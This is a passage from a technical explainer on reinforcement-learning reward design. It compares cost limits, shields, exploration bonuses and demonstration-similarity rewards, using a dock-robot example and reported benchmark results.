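Two years later Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated tasks in which robots move through clutter and incur a cost for touching the wrong things. They scored each algorithm relative to PPO, a standard policy-gradient method that ignored the costs. CPO kept 78% of PPO's return but still had 59% of PPO's cost above the limit. PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier, a simpler method, respected the limit much better, cutting the excess to 3%, but it kept only 24% of the return. OpenAI noted that this overturned the earlier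 result, which had favoured CPO.

### Limits and penalties compared

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained agents with 25 different fixed penalties, picked the best for each cost limit, and compared it with a learned multiplier that followed the update rule above. The table gives their results for four navigation tasks, averaged over ten runs.

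| Task | Cost limit | Fixed penalty: return / cost | Learned multiplier: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 43.4 / 3.9 | 42.4 / 9.6 |
| Circle | 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 |
| Goal | 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 |
| Goal | 25 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 |
| Button | 10 | 0.3 / 11.4 | 0.5 / 7.8 |
| Button | 25 | 3.8 / 14.1 | 5.6 / 26.7 |
| Push | 10 | 0.9 / 11.9 | 0.6 / 8.9 |
| Push | 25 | 5.0 / 28.1 | 4.4 / 25.4 |

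The learned multiplier met the stricter limit on all four tasks, while the fixed penalty met it on two. Otherwise the results are similar, so the multiplier's main advantage is that it finds a suitable penalty weight without a sweep of 25 weights. The update that Stooke and colleagues proposed was less reliable here, with an average cost of 27.5 on the Goal task when the limit was 10. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no update rule is best in every case.

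An untuned penalty can do far worse. *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) trained agents to collect data and then move to assigned end points. The agents took 18 steps on average with a Lagrangian penalty, 28 with no penalty for missing the end points, and 106 with a large fixed penalty.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, found the same difference in ease of tuning outside reinforcement learning. They trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. It met the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried for the multiplier, but with none of the same 20 values used as a fixed penalty, though they grant that a finer search might have found one that worked. They also argue that limits improve accountability, because anyone can check a stated limit and loosening it is a visible decision,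 whereas lowering a penalty looks like routine tuning. I find this the strongest argument for using a limit when other people rely on the requirement.

### Action masks and shields

The Lagrangian method discourages harmful actions, but the agent can still take them. An action mask removes forbidden actions from the agent's options before it chooses. If a mask forbids the ledge, the dock robot takes the long route from its first trip, and its reward function doesn't change. The designer has to keep the mask in place after training, because the goal reward still favours the ledge and the robot has never learned to avoid it.

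A shield checks each action that the policy proposes against a safety rule, and blocks, replaces or discourages it if necessary. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, explain that early shields used a model of the environment to look ahead, and could guarantee safety if the model and the rule were accurate. Probabilistic logic shields, which need no such model, multiply the policy's probability for each action by the chance that the action is safe, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. If the dock robot's policy is split evenly between the routes, and the ledge carries a 10% risk, the shield only lowers the chance of taking the ledge from 50% to 0.45/0.95 = 47%. If the policy always takes the ledge, the shield changes nothing. This kind of shield works well against actions that are almost certain to cause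 harm, but does little about a risk as low as 10%.

These shields usually look only one or a few steps ahead, and by then it may be too late to brake. Ascari and colleagues trained a network to estimate whether a whole manoeuvre, such as driving to the next intersection, would be safe. They tested it in a simulated city with pedestrians on the shortest route. On one map, the agent had to repeat its last move 30% of the time, as if carried along by momentum. Every method learned a nearly optimal route there, but with very different numbers of violations during training:

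| Compared with | Shield trained in advance | Shield trained along with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty | 99% fewer | 79% fewer |
| Lagrangian limit | 99% fewer | 80% fewer |
| One-step shield | 98% fewer | 75% fewer |

The first two rows imply that the penalty and the Lagrangian limit led to about the same number of violations. On a larger map, the agent with the penalty had few violations but didn't learn to solve the task. The agent with the Lagrangian limit solved it, but with only about a quarter fewer violations than an agent without any limit. The differences are large over ten runs per method, but the shield had advantages a real car wouldn't have. Its safety rules were correct, its sensors were noise-free, and the researchers had written the manoeuvres by hand.

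### Does the goal reward stay clean?

Constraints let the designer write a reward that describes only the task. Under the Lagrangian method, however, the agent still learns from a mixture of reward and cost, so some of the problems with penalties return.

One of them is overcaution. Suppose the untrained dock robot falls on half of its trips. With a limit of 0.05 and a step size of 1, the first update raises the multiplier by 0.45, which is more than the 0.1 at which standing still becomes the better choice for an untrained robot. Once the robot stands still, the multiplier falls by only 0.05 per update. With a limit of zero it never falls, because the robot's fall rate can't be below zero. In the experiments by Spoor and colleagues, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 cut the return of agents with a learned multiplier by 71% on the Goal task and by about 90% on the Button task, but made no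 real difference on the Circle task. Some of this loss is unavoidable under a stricter limit, and some may come from agents that stopped exploring too early.

The agent also has to break the limit to learn it. In the worked example, the robot took the ledge for 36 rounds before it switched. At 100 trips per round, that is about 360 falls. Rare accidents make this worse, since it takes about 3,000 trips without a fall to be 95% confident that the risk is below one in a thousand. Mani and colleagues say that an agent without prior information will probably violate its constraints while exploring.

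Simulators and prior data are the usual answers, but Ray and colleagues expect that accurate simulators won't exist for many problems, especially those that involve people. In the shielding experiment, the shield trained in advance on prior data almost eliminated violations. But someone has to collect such data, and collecting data on dangerous situations usually requires getting into them.

Another weakness is that a limit on average cost permits rare disasters. If the limit is 0.05 per trip, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident costing 50 is as acceptable as a 5% chance of a scratch costing 1. A designer can instead limit the probability of exceeding some total cost, or limit the average cost of the worst few percent of episodes, a measure called conditional value at risk. *Saute RL* (2022) compared such limits on a simulated car during training:

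| Type of limit | Task score | Average cost | Cost exceeded in 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.96 | 19.9 | 68 |
| Average cost (Lagrangian) | 2.91 | 16.7 | 64 |
| Conditional value at risk | 2.72 | 1.0 | 39 |
| Almost every episode (Sauté) | 2.81 | 0.2 | 0 |

The Sauté method adds the remaining safety budget to the state, so that the policy can choose safer actions as the budget runs out. It nearly eliminated the safety cost with a small loss in task score. This is encouraging, though acting safely may lower the score more in other tasks.

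None of these limits helps with anything the cost function leaves out. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that, with constraints, the problem of specifying what people want may only move from the reward to the cost. They reply that methods for learning rewards from human data can learn costs too, and they conjecture that a rule such as not hitting people should carry over from one task to another better than a reward for assembling a particular product. Mani and colleagues provide some support for this conjecture, since a network that had learned to predict danger in a button-pressing task also helped in a navigation task with the same simulated robot.

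### When to block actions

Blocking an action is the right choice when a single failure is irreversible and the designer can recognise the dangerous action in advance. If a fall destroys the only robot, a multiplier that rises after falls is useless. Forbidding the ledge prevents that loss and lowers the expected return from 0.656 to 0.478, a modest reduction compared with losing the robot.

If a fall takes up ten minutes of somebody's time, a limit on falls makes more sense than a mask on the ledge, because the robot can still discover the slow crossing. If nobody can say how many falls are too many, Ramirez and colleagues would use an ordinary penalty, since a hard limit would impose a threshold that isn't part of the problem.

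Blocking dangerous actions requires the designer to know more about them than the agent does, whereas the usual reason for rewarding only the goal is that the designer may know less than the agent about how to reach it. Designers often do know more about a ledge, a motor's torque limit or a command that deletes files. They are less likely to know more when harm depends on a long chain of ordinary actions, each of which looks safe by itself. Ray and colleagues also reject a blanket ban on irreversible actions, because it would rule out the good ones too.

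## Rewarding exploration

A mask or a limit keeps the dock robot out of some places, but it doesn't stop the robot from settling on the first route that works. A designer can encourage the robot to explore by adding a bonus for unfamiliar states. The sign of the ordinary reward can also encourage exploration, often without the designer noticing.

### Step costs and optimistic starting values

Suppose the robot's Q-values start at 0 and its only reward is −1 for every move. Any action it tries gets an estimate below 0, while untried actions stay at 0. After one trip along the long route, the first move of that route has a negative estimate, so the robot takes the short route next time, even if it never acts at random. If the only reward instead comes at the dock, the robot has nothing to guide it until it first gets there, and afterwards it tends to repeat whatever worked.

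In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons examined how long a Q-learner takes to find a goal for the first time. They assumed that an action taken in a given state always has the same result and that the learner can get from any state to any other. If Q-values start at 0 and each move earns a reward of −1, the learner finds the goal in at most O(n³) moves, where n is the number of states. No method that starts without a map has a better worst case in terms of n.

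One of their examples is a row of states in which the agent can move one state forward or jump back to any earlier state. Any method without a map needs at least (n³ − n)/6 moves to reach the far end if it tries the actions in an unlucky order, or 165 moves for 10 states. With a goal reward and Q-values that start at 0, the learner has to reach the end of the same 10-state row by chance, which takes about 703,000 moves on average.

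Earlier researchers had concluded that a learner without prior knowledge needs exponential time to solve such problems. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996), Koenig and Simmons proved that either penalizing each move or changing the starting values makes them tractable. Wiewiora explains this by where the Q-values start. Finding the goal can take exponential time if they start below their correct levels, but takes only polynomial time if they start above them and actions have fixed results.

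A starting value of 0 is therefore optimistic under a step cost, where the correct values are negative, and pessimistic under a goal reward, where they are positive. The designer can keep the dock reward and start every Q-value at 1, the most the robot can earn. If the robot tries an action that earns nothing, that action's estimate falls toward 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so untried actions look better.

This makes exploration systematic but not careful, since the robot has as much reason to step off the ledge as to try anything else. The robot can also waste moves returning to places where untried actions remain. In another of Koenig and Simmons's environments, with 101 states, a Q-learner can need 62,475 moves to reach the goal. A version that stores a map and takes the shortest known path to its next untried action needs at most 3,974.

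### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, is equivalent to choosing different starting Q-values. Wiewiora's proof compares two Q-learners that have the same experiences. The shaped learner starts from Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) in addition to the task reward. The unshaped learner starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the task reward. The proof shows by induction that, at every step of training, each Q-value has changed from its starting value by the same amount in both learners.

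Before training, Δ is 0 for both. Suppose it is still equal after some number of moves, and the next move leads from s to s′ with a task reward of r. Each learner adjusts its Q-value in proportion to an error, the gap between the new evidence and its estimate. The shaped learner's error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max[Q₀(s′, a′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Δ(s, a)

and the unshaped learner's error is

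r + γ max[Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s, a)

where each maximum is over the next action a′. Φ(s′) is the same for every a′, so it can move outside the maximum, which makes the two errors equal. Both learners then change the same Q-value by the same amount, so Δ stays equal.

The two learners' Q-values in state s always differ by Φ(s), whatever the action. Both learners therefore behave identically under any rule that depends only on the gaps between Q-values, such as usually taking the action with the highest Q-value and occasionally a random one.

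This explains why the dock potential of −0.5 per remaining move gives the robot 0.2 for standing still at the start. The potential has the same effect as starting the Q-values there at −2, which is too low because the robot can't earn less than 0. Standing still moves the estimate toward 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8, and the 0.2 is the difference between the two values.

Adding a constant c to every reward is also equivalent to using a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state (Müller and Kudenko, 2025, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*). With a discount factor of 0.9, a step cost of −1 corresponds to a potential of 10, or to Q-values that start 10 higher.

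The step cost no longer matches a potential-based reward when an episode ends. Final states need a potential of 0, so a potential-based reward would subtract 10 on the last move, whereas the step cost subtracts only 1. The difference of 9 is in effect a reward for ending the episode, which is why a step cost can make falling off the ledge attractive.

### Shifting a potential

Since a potential acts as a set of starting values, its overall level affects exploration even though it doesn't affect the best policy. Müller and Kudenko derive a condition for when trying an action once makes it look better. If every Q-value starts at Q_init, the first update raises the estimate when

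task reward + shaping reward > (1 − γ) × Q_init

and lowers it when the left side is smaller. A helpful potential should raise the estimate for moves toward better states and lower it for moves away and for standing still.

Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except the final ones adds b to every reward except the one on the last move. Setting b to (1 − γ)Q_init minus the usual reward per step cancels the effects of the starting values and any step cost.

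For the dock robot, both of those are 0, so the formula gives a shift of 0 and the robot still gets 0.2 for standing still. The potential is negative, and discounting brings a negative number closer to 0, so the robot is rewarded for staying put. For a goal reward of 1 and starting values of 0, Müller and Kudenko's conditions require a potential between 0 and 1 in every state that isn't final. The dock potential spans 1.5, so the designer has to shrink it as well as shift it, for example to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for the positions from the start to the last one before the dock. The table gives the total reward for a move under three versions.

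| Move | Original potential (−2 to −0.5) | Raised by 2.5 (0.5 to 2) | Shrunk and raised (0.1 to 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step forward from the start | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Stand still at the start | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Cross the ledge safely | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Fall off the ledge | 1.50 | −1.00 | −0.30 |
| Reach the dock | 1.50 | −1.00 | 0.30 |

Under the original potential, falling looks as good as docking to an untrained robot. Raising the potential makes both look equally bad. Only the third version rewards progress and discourages standing still and falling from the first try.

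Müller and Kudenko tested the shift in a 25 × 25 grid with a potential that was a perfect guide to the goal, a discount factor of 0.95, and initial Q-values of −1, 0 or 1. With a goal reward, the learner found the best path within 250,000 steps only when the shift matched the initial value, although the matching shifts differed by just 0.05 per step.

With a step cost, the right shift worked in some runs and failed in others. It made the potentials so negative that ending an episode, even by running out of time, gave a shaping reward of about 20. In some runs, the agent kept returning to the square where time had run out. In Mountain Car, where a neural network must learn to rock a car out of a valley under a step cost, the shift that cancelled that cost gave the best results over ten runs. A network's starting values are harder to control than a table's, because training on one state also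 changes the estimates for others.

### Four kinds of explicit bonus

Optimistic starting values stop encouraging exploration once the agent has corrected them. An exploration bonus instead gives the agent extra reward during training for visiting unfamiliar states or varying its actions.

A count bonus shrinks with each visit to a state:

bonus = β/√n(s)

Here n(s) is the number of visits so far, including the current one, and β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 0.1, the first visit earns 0.1, the fourth 0.05 and the hundredth 0.01. The bonus shrinks at the same rate as the typical error of an average, since both halve when the number of visits quadruples. For example, the robot's estimate of the 10% risk of falling has a typical error of 6 percentage points after 25 trips along the ledge and 3 points after 100.

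Counting works poorly when exact states rarely recur, as with camera images. Some methods group similar images together and count those. A prediction-error bonus avoids counting by training a network to predict the next state:

bonus = β × ‖predicted s′ − actual s′‖²

The double bars stand for the distance between the two. If the robot predicts it will arrive at position (2, 1) but ends up at (2.5, 1), the squared error is 0.25. Once its predictions are within 0.1 of the actual position, the squared error is at most 0.01.

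Random network distillation, or RND, uses a network g with fixed random weights, which turns each state into a list of numbers. A second network, ĝ, learns to reproduce those numbers for the states that the agent visits:

bonus = β × ‖ĝ(s) − g(s)‖²

For a new doorway, the fixed network might output (0.3, −0.8) and the learning network (0.1, −0.2), so the squared error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40. After several visits, the learning network might output (0.28, −0.75), with an error of about 0.003. The outputs have no meaning of their own, but the error tends to be low in places the agent has visited often.

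An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its choices across several actions:

bonus = −β × Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. With four equally likely actions, the bonus is 1.39 × β. If the policy chooses one action 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, it falls to 0.17 × β. Because this bonus depends on the choice of action and not on where the action leads, a robot can earn all of it while wandering around its starting point. Some developers of language models use it against a loss of variety in the models' answers.

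A bonus in the reward does not change an action's estimate until the agent has tried that action or something similar, so the bonus alone would not lead the dock robot away from a long route that already works. The designer can instead add the bonus to the Q-values when the robot chooses an action. Suppose β is 1 and an untried action counts as having one visit. The ledge route then scores 0 + 1 = 1, while the long route scores 0.478 + 1/√n after n trips. After four trips the long route's score drops to 0.978, so the robot tries the ledge.

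### How exploration bonuses go wrong

A prediction-error bonus can attract the agent to noise. Suppose a lamp beside the robot's path switches on and off at random. The best possible prediction is halfway between on and off, which always has a squared error of 0.25. With β = 0.5, the robot earns 0.125 per move for watching the lamp, or 1.25 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. Going to the dock is worth only 0.656. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which an agent became "addicted" to a screen of random images. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. RND is less vulnerable because the output of its fixed network depends only on the current state, but a screen that never stops showing new images could still attract the agent.

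Even without noise, a bonus can be worth more than reaching the goal promptly. With a discount factor of 0.995, delaying a goal reward of 1 by one move reduces its value by 0.005. If every new square earns a bonus of 0.025, the best policy includes detours. This incentive fades over training if the program counts visits across all episodes, but persists if the counts reset with each episode.

Bonuses also draw agents toward danger, because an agent has usually spent little time in places where it gets hurt. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, agents with an RND bonus tend to seek out risky situations, a behavior researchers call "dancing with skulls".

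A penalty that keeps the agent away from a dangerous state also keeps that state unfamiliar. Suppose the designer penalizes the dock robot 0.2 for each move onto the ledge, enough to make the long route better, and adds a count bonus with β = 0.5. The first move onto the ledge then gives a net reward of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. By the sixth visit, the bonus has fallen to 0.204 and almost cancels the penalty, so the robot is rewarded about as if the ledge were ordinary floor. If the robot stays away after its seventh visit, the bonus stops shrinking at 0.19, which still offsets about 94% of the penalty.

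The opposite problem is a bonus that disappears too early. Suppose the robot explores most of one corridor, then finds a second where every square is new. By the time it finishes the second, it has used up most of the bonus on the way back to the first. The unexplored squares at the end of the first corridor would still earn the full bonus, but the squares leading to them earn too little to guide the robot there. The Go-Explore method addresses this by storing promising states and returning to them before exploring further.

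### Keeping the best policy intact

The simplest protection is to gradually reduce the bonus to zero during training, as Behboudian and colleagues do with advice, but the bonus may reach zero before the agent has found the goal.

Forbes and colleagues' potential-based intrinsic motivation, or PBIM, keeps the bonus but takes it back at the end of each episode. On the last move the agent receives no new bonus and loses the value of all earlier ones, adjusted for discounting. Suppose the dock robot earns a bonus of 0.1 on each of its first three moves and docks on the fourth. The deduction is

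0.1/0.9³ + 0.1/0.9² + 0.1/0.9 = 0.372

Discounted to the start, this is worth 0.271, the same as the three bonuses together. Every trajectory therefore has a net bonus of zero. The proof requires that a bonus doesn't depend on the agent's future actions, which is true of counts, prediction errors and RND.

An agent that always receives a large deduction on its last move may learn to avoid ending the episode, even by reaching the goal. A normalised version reduces this problem by first subtracting the average bonus, so that typical bonuses and deductions are both near zero.

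Forbes and colleagues tested PBIM in a grid where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach the goal. The bonus was a weight divided by the number of times the agent had visited a position in the current episode. The table shows how many training steps each agent needed to solve the task consistently and the average length of its episodes afterwards.

| Bonus weight and discount factor | Plain bonus | Normalised PBIM | No bonus |
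|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 and 0.99 | 1.46 million; 37.3 moves | 1.67 million; 36.4 moves | 2.95 million; 35.9 moves |
| 0.02 and 0.995 | 2.88 million; 60.5 moves | 1.67 million; 51.8 moves | Not solved |
| 0.025 and 0.995 | 6.07 million; 62.0 moves | 1.26 million; 51.2 moves | Not solved |

The plain bonus did worst where it was largest relative to the reward lost through a delay. PBIM without normalisation failed in both harder settings. The statistical tests compared episodes from the end of training, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs. Ten runs per method in a small cliff-walking task showed a similar pattern. The agent with a plain RND bonus never reached the goal, while the agent with normalised PBIM matched the one without a bonus.

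#### Montezuma's Revenge

PBIM failed in longer episodes. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried it with RND in Montezuma's Revenge, where agents rarely find any reward without an exploration bonus, and the agent never scored a point. The deduction for a bonus grows exponentially with the time since the agent received it. With a discount factor of 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 0.01 after 1,000 moves takes a deduction of about 232.

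A related method that took back each bonus one move later avoided these huge numbers but still scored significantly below plain RND. Fading the bonus to zero halfway through training worked well at first, but the agent's score fell as the bonus neared zero and never recovered.

The researchers' alternative, called ADOPS, changes a bonus only when it would alter which actions look best. The learner keeps separate estimates of future task rewards and future bonuses. Let V be the expected task return of the current policy, Q the expected task return after a particular action, F the bonus for that action, and W and W′ the expected future bonuses before and after it. The agent receives

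min(F, V − Q + W − γW′ − ε) if Q is below V

max(F, V − Q + W − γW′) otherwise

where ε is a tiny positive number. Suppose the dock robot's policy is to take the ledge, worth 0.656, and it considers the long route, worth 0.478. If it expects no other bonuses, the limit on the bonus for the long route is just under 0.178. A bonus of 0.1 remains unchanged, but ADOPS cuts a bonus of 0.3 to just below the limit, so the ledge stays slightly better.

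All three variants of ADOPS scored higher on average than plain RND over 20 runs each, but the difference was statistically significant only for the variant that introduced the correction gradually (p = 0.038). With three variants in the comparison, this is modest evidence of an improvement.

The gradual version may have done best because the correction depends on value estimates that are poor early in training. Until the agent has found a task reward, it can't tell which actions lead to one. The proof that ADOPS preserves the best policy assumes accurate values and a learner that settles on a stable policy, so it doesn't apply to early training. Preserving the best policy also doesn't ensure that the agent finds it, and plain RND, which has no such guarantee, beat the earlier methods that do.

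### Exploring without a bonus

Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober (2026), in *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, leave the reward unchanged and guide exploration with subgoals. Their method, SIERL, keeps a list of state-action pairs at the edge of what the agent knows. At the start of each episode it picks one as a subgoal, and after reaching it the agent heads for the main goal. Because the list stays in memory, the agent doesn't lose track of promising places, as it can when exploration depends on a bonus that runs out.

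SIERL decides what belongs on the list by scoring how familiar a path is. A state with N visits scores N/(N + 1), and a path's score is the product of its states' scores. A path through three states with nine visits each scores 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. SIERL drops pairs that score above a set threshold. It favours the remaining pairs that the agent has already practised and that seem to lie on a short route to the goal.

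Sotirchos and colleagues tested SIERL in small grid worlds with a reward of −1 per step, running each method ten times. In hallways that required up to six precise moves in a row, SIERL reached the main goal about as reliably as an agent with novelty bonuses and more reliably than hindsight experience replay. In a grid of four connected rooms, the agent with novelty bonuses did better. SIERL's clearest advantage was in reaching other, randomly chosen goals in the larger grids, where it beat every alternative. It relies on visit counts and on thresholds that the designer sets for each environment, so its value for robots with cameras is untested.

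### When a bonus helps

Whether a bonus is worth adding depends partly on what the agent already learns from the reward. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested this by having agents find an invisible path by trial and error. A step off the path sent the agent back to the start, so it had to remember which squares were safe. They combined four reward functions with two bonuses for novelty within an episode, E3B and NovelD, and trained ten agents for each combination. The table gives the success rates of two types of network with strong memory, RetNet and GatedDeltaNet.

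| Task reward | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 16%, 17% | 56%, 63% | 53%, 59% |
| Goal, with a small penalty for leaving the path | 0%, 0% | 55%, 58% | 57%, 59% |
| Goal, plus reward for progress along the path | 75%, 67% | 61%, 65% | 78%, 82% |
| Goal, plus reward for re-entering known squares | 7%, 2% | 55%, 62% | 53%, 57% |

The penalty was only 1/128 per wrong step, and an agent that knew the path would never incur it. Yet it stopped every type of network from succeeding, much as a large fall penalty makes an untrained dock robot stand still. The agents still chose their actions quite randomly, but they stayed on squares they knew to be safe, so an entropy bonus might not have helped. Both novelty bonuses restored exploration.

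The bonus didn't have to be larger than the penalty to have this effect. Malegaonkar and colleagues report that E3B's bonus per step was 2.6 times the penalty, while NovelD's was only 0.3 times. But NovelD gives a bonus only on first visits, so if that figure is an average over all steps, the bonus on those visits may have been much larger.

How often a reward gives feedback is a poor guide to whether an exploration bonus will help. The two dense rewards gave feedback about equally often, but only the reward for progress taught the agents which squares to remember. With that reward, E3B made RetNet worse and hardly changed GatedDeltaNet, while NovelD helped GatedDeltaNet considerably. With the reward for re-entering known squares, the agents had little success without a bonus.

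The benefit also depended on the agent's memory. With the goal reward alone, E3B raised the success rates of two older types of memory network, LSTM and GRU, by only 3 to 4 percentage points. For an agent with no memory, it lowered the rate from 6% to zero. In a separate task, where the agent had to repeat a list of symbols in reverse, neither bonus made much difference, because the agent saw the same symbols whatever it did.

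## Rewarding similarity to an ideal trajectory

Exploration bonuses help an agent find good behaviour that nobody has shown it, but often a person could demonstrate that behaviour. For example, a person can steer the dock robot to the dock by hand, and the designer can then reward the robot for how closely its own trips match the recorded one. Designers use such similarity rewards mainly where good behaviour is easier to show than to score. Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) point out in *DeepMimic* that simulated characters rewarded only for moving forward often walk lopsidedly and wave their limbs about, and that extra penalties for effort or impact help only modestly.

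A similarity reward assumes that the demonstrated trajectory is good, that the distance measure covers the features that matter, and that staying close to the demonstration helps achieve the goal. The last assumption is true by definition when similarity is the goal, as in animation or when biologists want simulated animals to move like real ones. In tests on artificial data in *Data-driven simulator of multi-animal behavior with unknown dynamics* (Fujii, Tsutsui and colleagues, 2025), simulated predators caught their prey in almost every trial but took much shorter paths than the ones they were supposed to reproduce. For a robot that has to reach a dock, similarity is useful only if it helps the robot get there.

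### A demonstration of the long route

Suppose a cautious person steers the dock robot along the long route. The designer keeps the dock reward of 1 and adds a reward of b for every move that leaves the robot on the demonstrated route, not counting the dock itself. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected returns are

Long route: 0.478 + 5.217 × b

Ledge: 0.656

Staying on the demonstrated route forever: 10 × b

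If b is below 0.034, the trained robot still takes the ledge. Between 0.034 and 0.1 it takes the long route. Above 0.1 it never docks, because lingering on the route brings more reward than finishing it.

Whether the middle range is an improvement depends on why the person chose the long route, which the similarity reward doesn't take into account. If they were worried about falls, the demonstration contains information that the dock reward leaves out, and b acts as a fall penalty. If they didn't know about the ledge, and nobody minds the falls, the robot gives up a better route without any benefit.

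### Tracking frame by frame

DeepMimic trained simulated characters to reproduce recorded human movements, and researchers still use its form of reward. At each time step it compares the character's pose with the pose at the same moment of the recording:

reward = 0.65 × pose + 0.1 × velocity + 0.15 × hands and feet + 0.1 × centre of mass

Each of the four terms is 1 for a perfect match and falls toward 0 as the error grows. The term for hands and feet, for example, is

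exp(−40 × Σ ‖p̂ − p‖²)

where p is the position of a hand or foot in metres, p̂ is its position in the recording, and the sum runs over all four. If one hand is 10 cm off, the term drops to 0.67. At 20 cm it is 0.20 and at 30 cm it is 0.03, so a character that is far off gets almost no guidance from this term. The policy also receives a number that runs from 0 to 1 over the course of the movement, since otherwise it couldn't tell which pose the reward currently calls for. For tasks such as throwing a ball at a target, Peng and colleagues added a weighted task reward.

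Their humanoid learned 24 movements this way. It earned 98.5% of the maximum similarity reward for walking, 73% for a backflip and 49% for a front flip. An episode ended if the head or torso hit the ground, so a fall forfeited the positive rewards from the remaining steps. A reward of minus the distance from the recording could have encouraged early falls, as a penalty on every step can.

Tracking requires the agent to match the demonstrator's timing. An agent that performs every movement correctly but starts a second late is in the wrong pose for most of the episode.

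### Matching without a clock

Dynamic time warping removes the clock. It pairs up the frames of two trajectories so that the total distance between paired frames is as small as possible:

cost = min over pairings of Σ d(learner frame, demonstration frame)

The pairing must match the first frame to the first and the last to the last, and it can't go backwards, but it can match one frame to several. Abyaneh, Boroujeni and colleagues (2024), in *Contractive Dynamical Imitation Policies for Efficient Out-of-Sample Recovery*, use this pairing to train a policy directly on demonstrations. They value it because its cost is zero when two trajectories follow the same path at different speeds, and in robotics the path usually matters more than the speed.

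Optimal transport ignores order altogether. It treats each trajectory as a pile of frames with equal weights and finds the cheapest way to turn one pile into the other. If μ(t, j) is the weight moved from learner frame t to demonstration frame j, and μ* is the cheapest plan, the reward at step t is

−Σⱼ d(learner frame t, demonstration frame j) × μ*(t, j)

Suppose the demonstration visits A, B and C, one unit apart on a line, and the learner visits C, B and A. Optimal transport pairs A with A, B with B and C with C. The total distance is zero, so the learner gets the same score as one that visits the points in the right order. Tracking gives the reversed path a distance of 2 + 0 + 2 = 4.

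Adding a fourth step, in which the demonstrator waits at C, reveals other differences. The table lists total distances, where each frame has a weight of 1.

| Learner | Positions | Tracking | Dynamic time warping | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | A, B, C, C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One step late | A, A, B, C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Stuck at B | A, B, B, B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| In reverse | C, C, B, A | 6 | 6 | 0 |

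Tracking gives the same score to the late learner, which reaches C, and the one that never leaves B. Optimal transport also scores them equally, because it compares how much time each trajectory spends at each place.

Dynamic time warping ranks all four learners sensibly here, but not in a longer episode. If the demonstration is A, B, C and the episode lasts 100 steps, a learner that stays at B from step 2 to step 99 and then moves to C has a total distance of zero, while one that never leaves B has a total of only 1. A learner that has reached B therefore gains almost nothing by moving to C.

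### Rewarding ordered coverage

Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, describe these failures and propose a reward that checks whether the agent has covered the demonstration's frames in order. Their method, ORCA, first turns distance into a probability that the agent is at demonstration frame j at time t:

P(t, j) = exp(−λ × d(t, j))

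where λ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. It then calculates how well the agent has covered the first j frames by time t:

C(t, j) = max{C(t−1, j), C(t, j−1) × P(t, j)}

The second term multiplies the coverage of the earlier frames by how well the agent matches frame j now, so a good match counts for little if the agent skipped them. Taking the maximum lets the agent keep credit for frames it has already covered. The reward at time t is the coverage of every frame except the last, multiplied by the probability that the agent is at the last frame now, so the agent has a reason to stay there.

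With λ = 1, the learner in the table that is on time earns a total of 2.14, the one that is one step late earns 1.15, the one stuck at B earns 0.41, and the one that goes in reverse earns 0.17. Most designers would want this order.

Huey and colleagues tested the reward on ten tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The agent had one video of each task, sped up five to ten times after the first fifth. The score was the number of steps the agent spent in a successful state, divided by the same count for the demonstrator.

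| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| ORCA | 0.50 |
| ORCA without pretraining | 0.49 |
| Threshold rule | 0.16 |
| TemporalOT | 0.11 |
| Optimal transport | 0.04 |
| Dynamic time warping | 0.01 |

TemporalOT is a form of optimal transport that matches only frames at roughly the same point in the two trajectories. This enforces the order of the frames but pushes the agent to spend equal time on each one, so the agent often runs out of time when the video's speed varies. RoboCLIP, which compares whole videos, failed on every task.

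The paper's headline 4.5-fold improvement is over TemporalOT, and the improvement over the threshold rule is about threefold. The threshold rule moves on to the next video frame once the agent is close enough to the current one. It beat all the frame-matching methods, so even a crude way of enforcing the order of frames seems to help a good deal.

Scores also varied widely between tasks. ORCA scored 1.25 on pushing a bottle with a stick, exceeding 1 because the agent finished sooner than the demonstrator, but it scored 0.04 or less on inserting a block, pushing a small cylinder and putting a basketball in a hoop.

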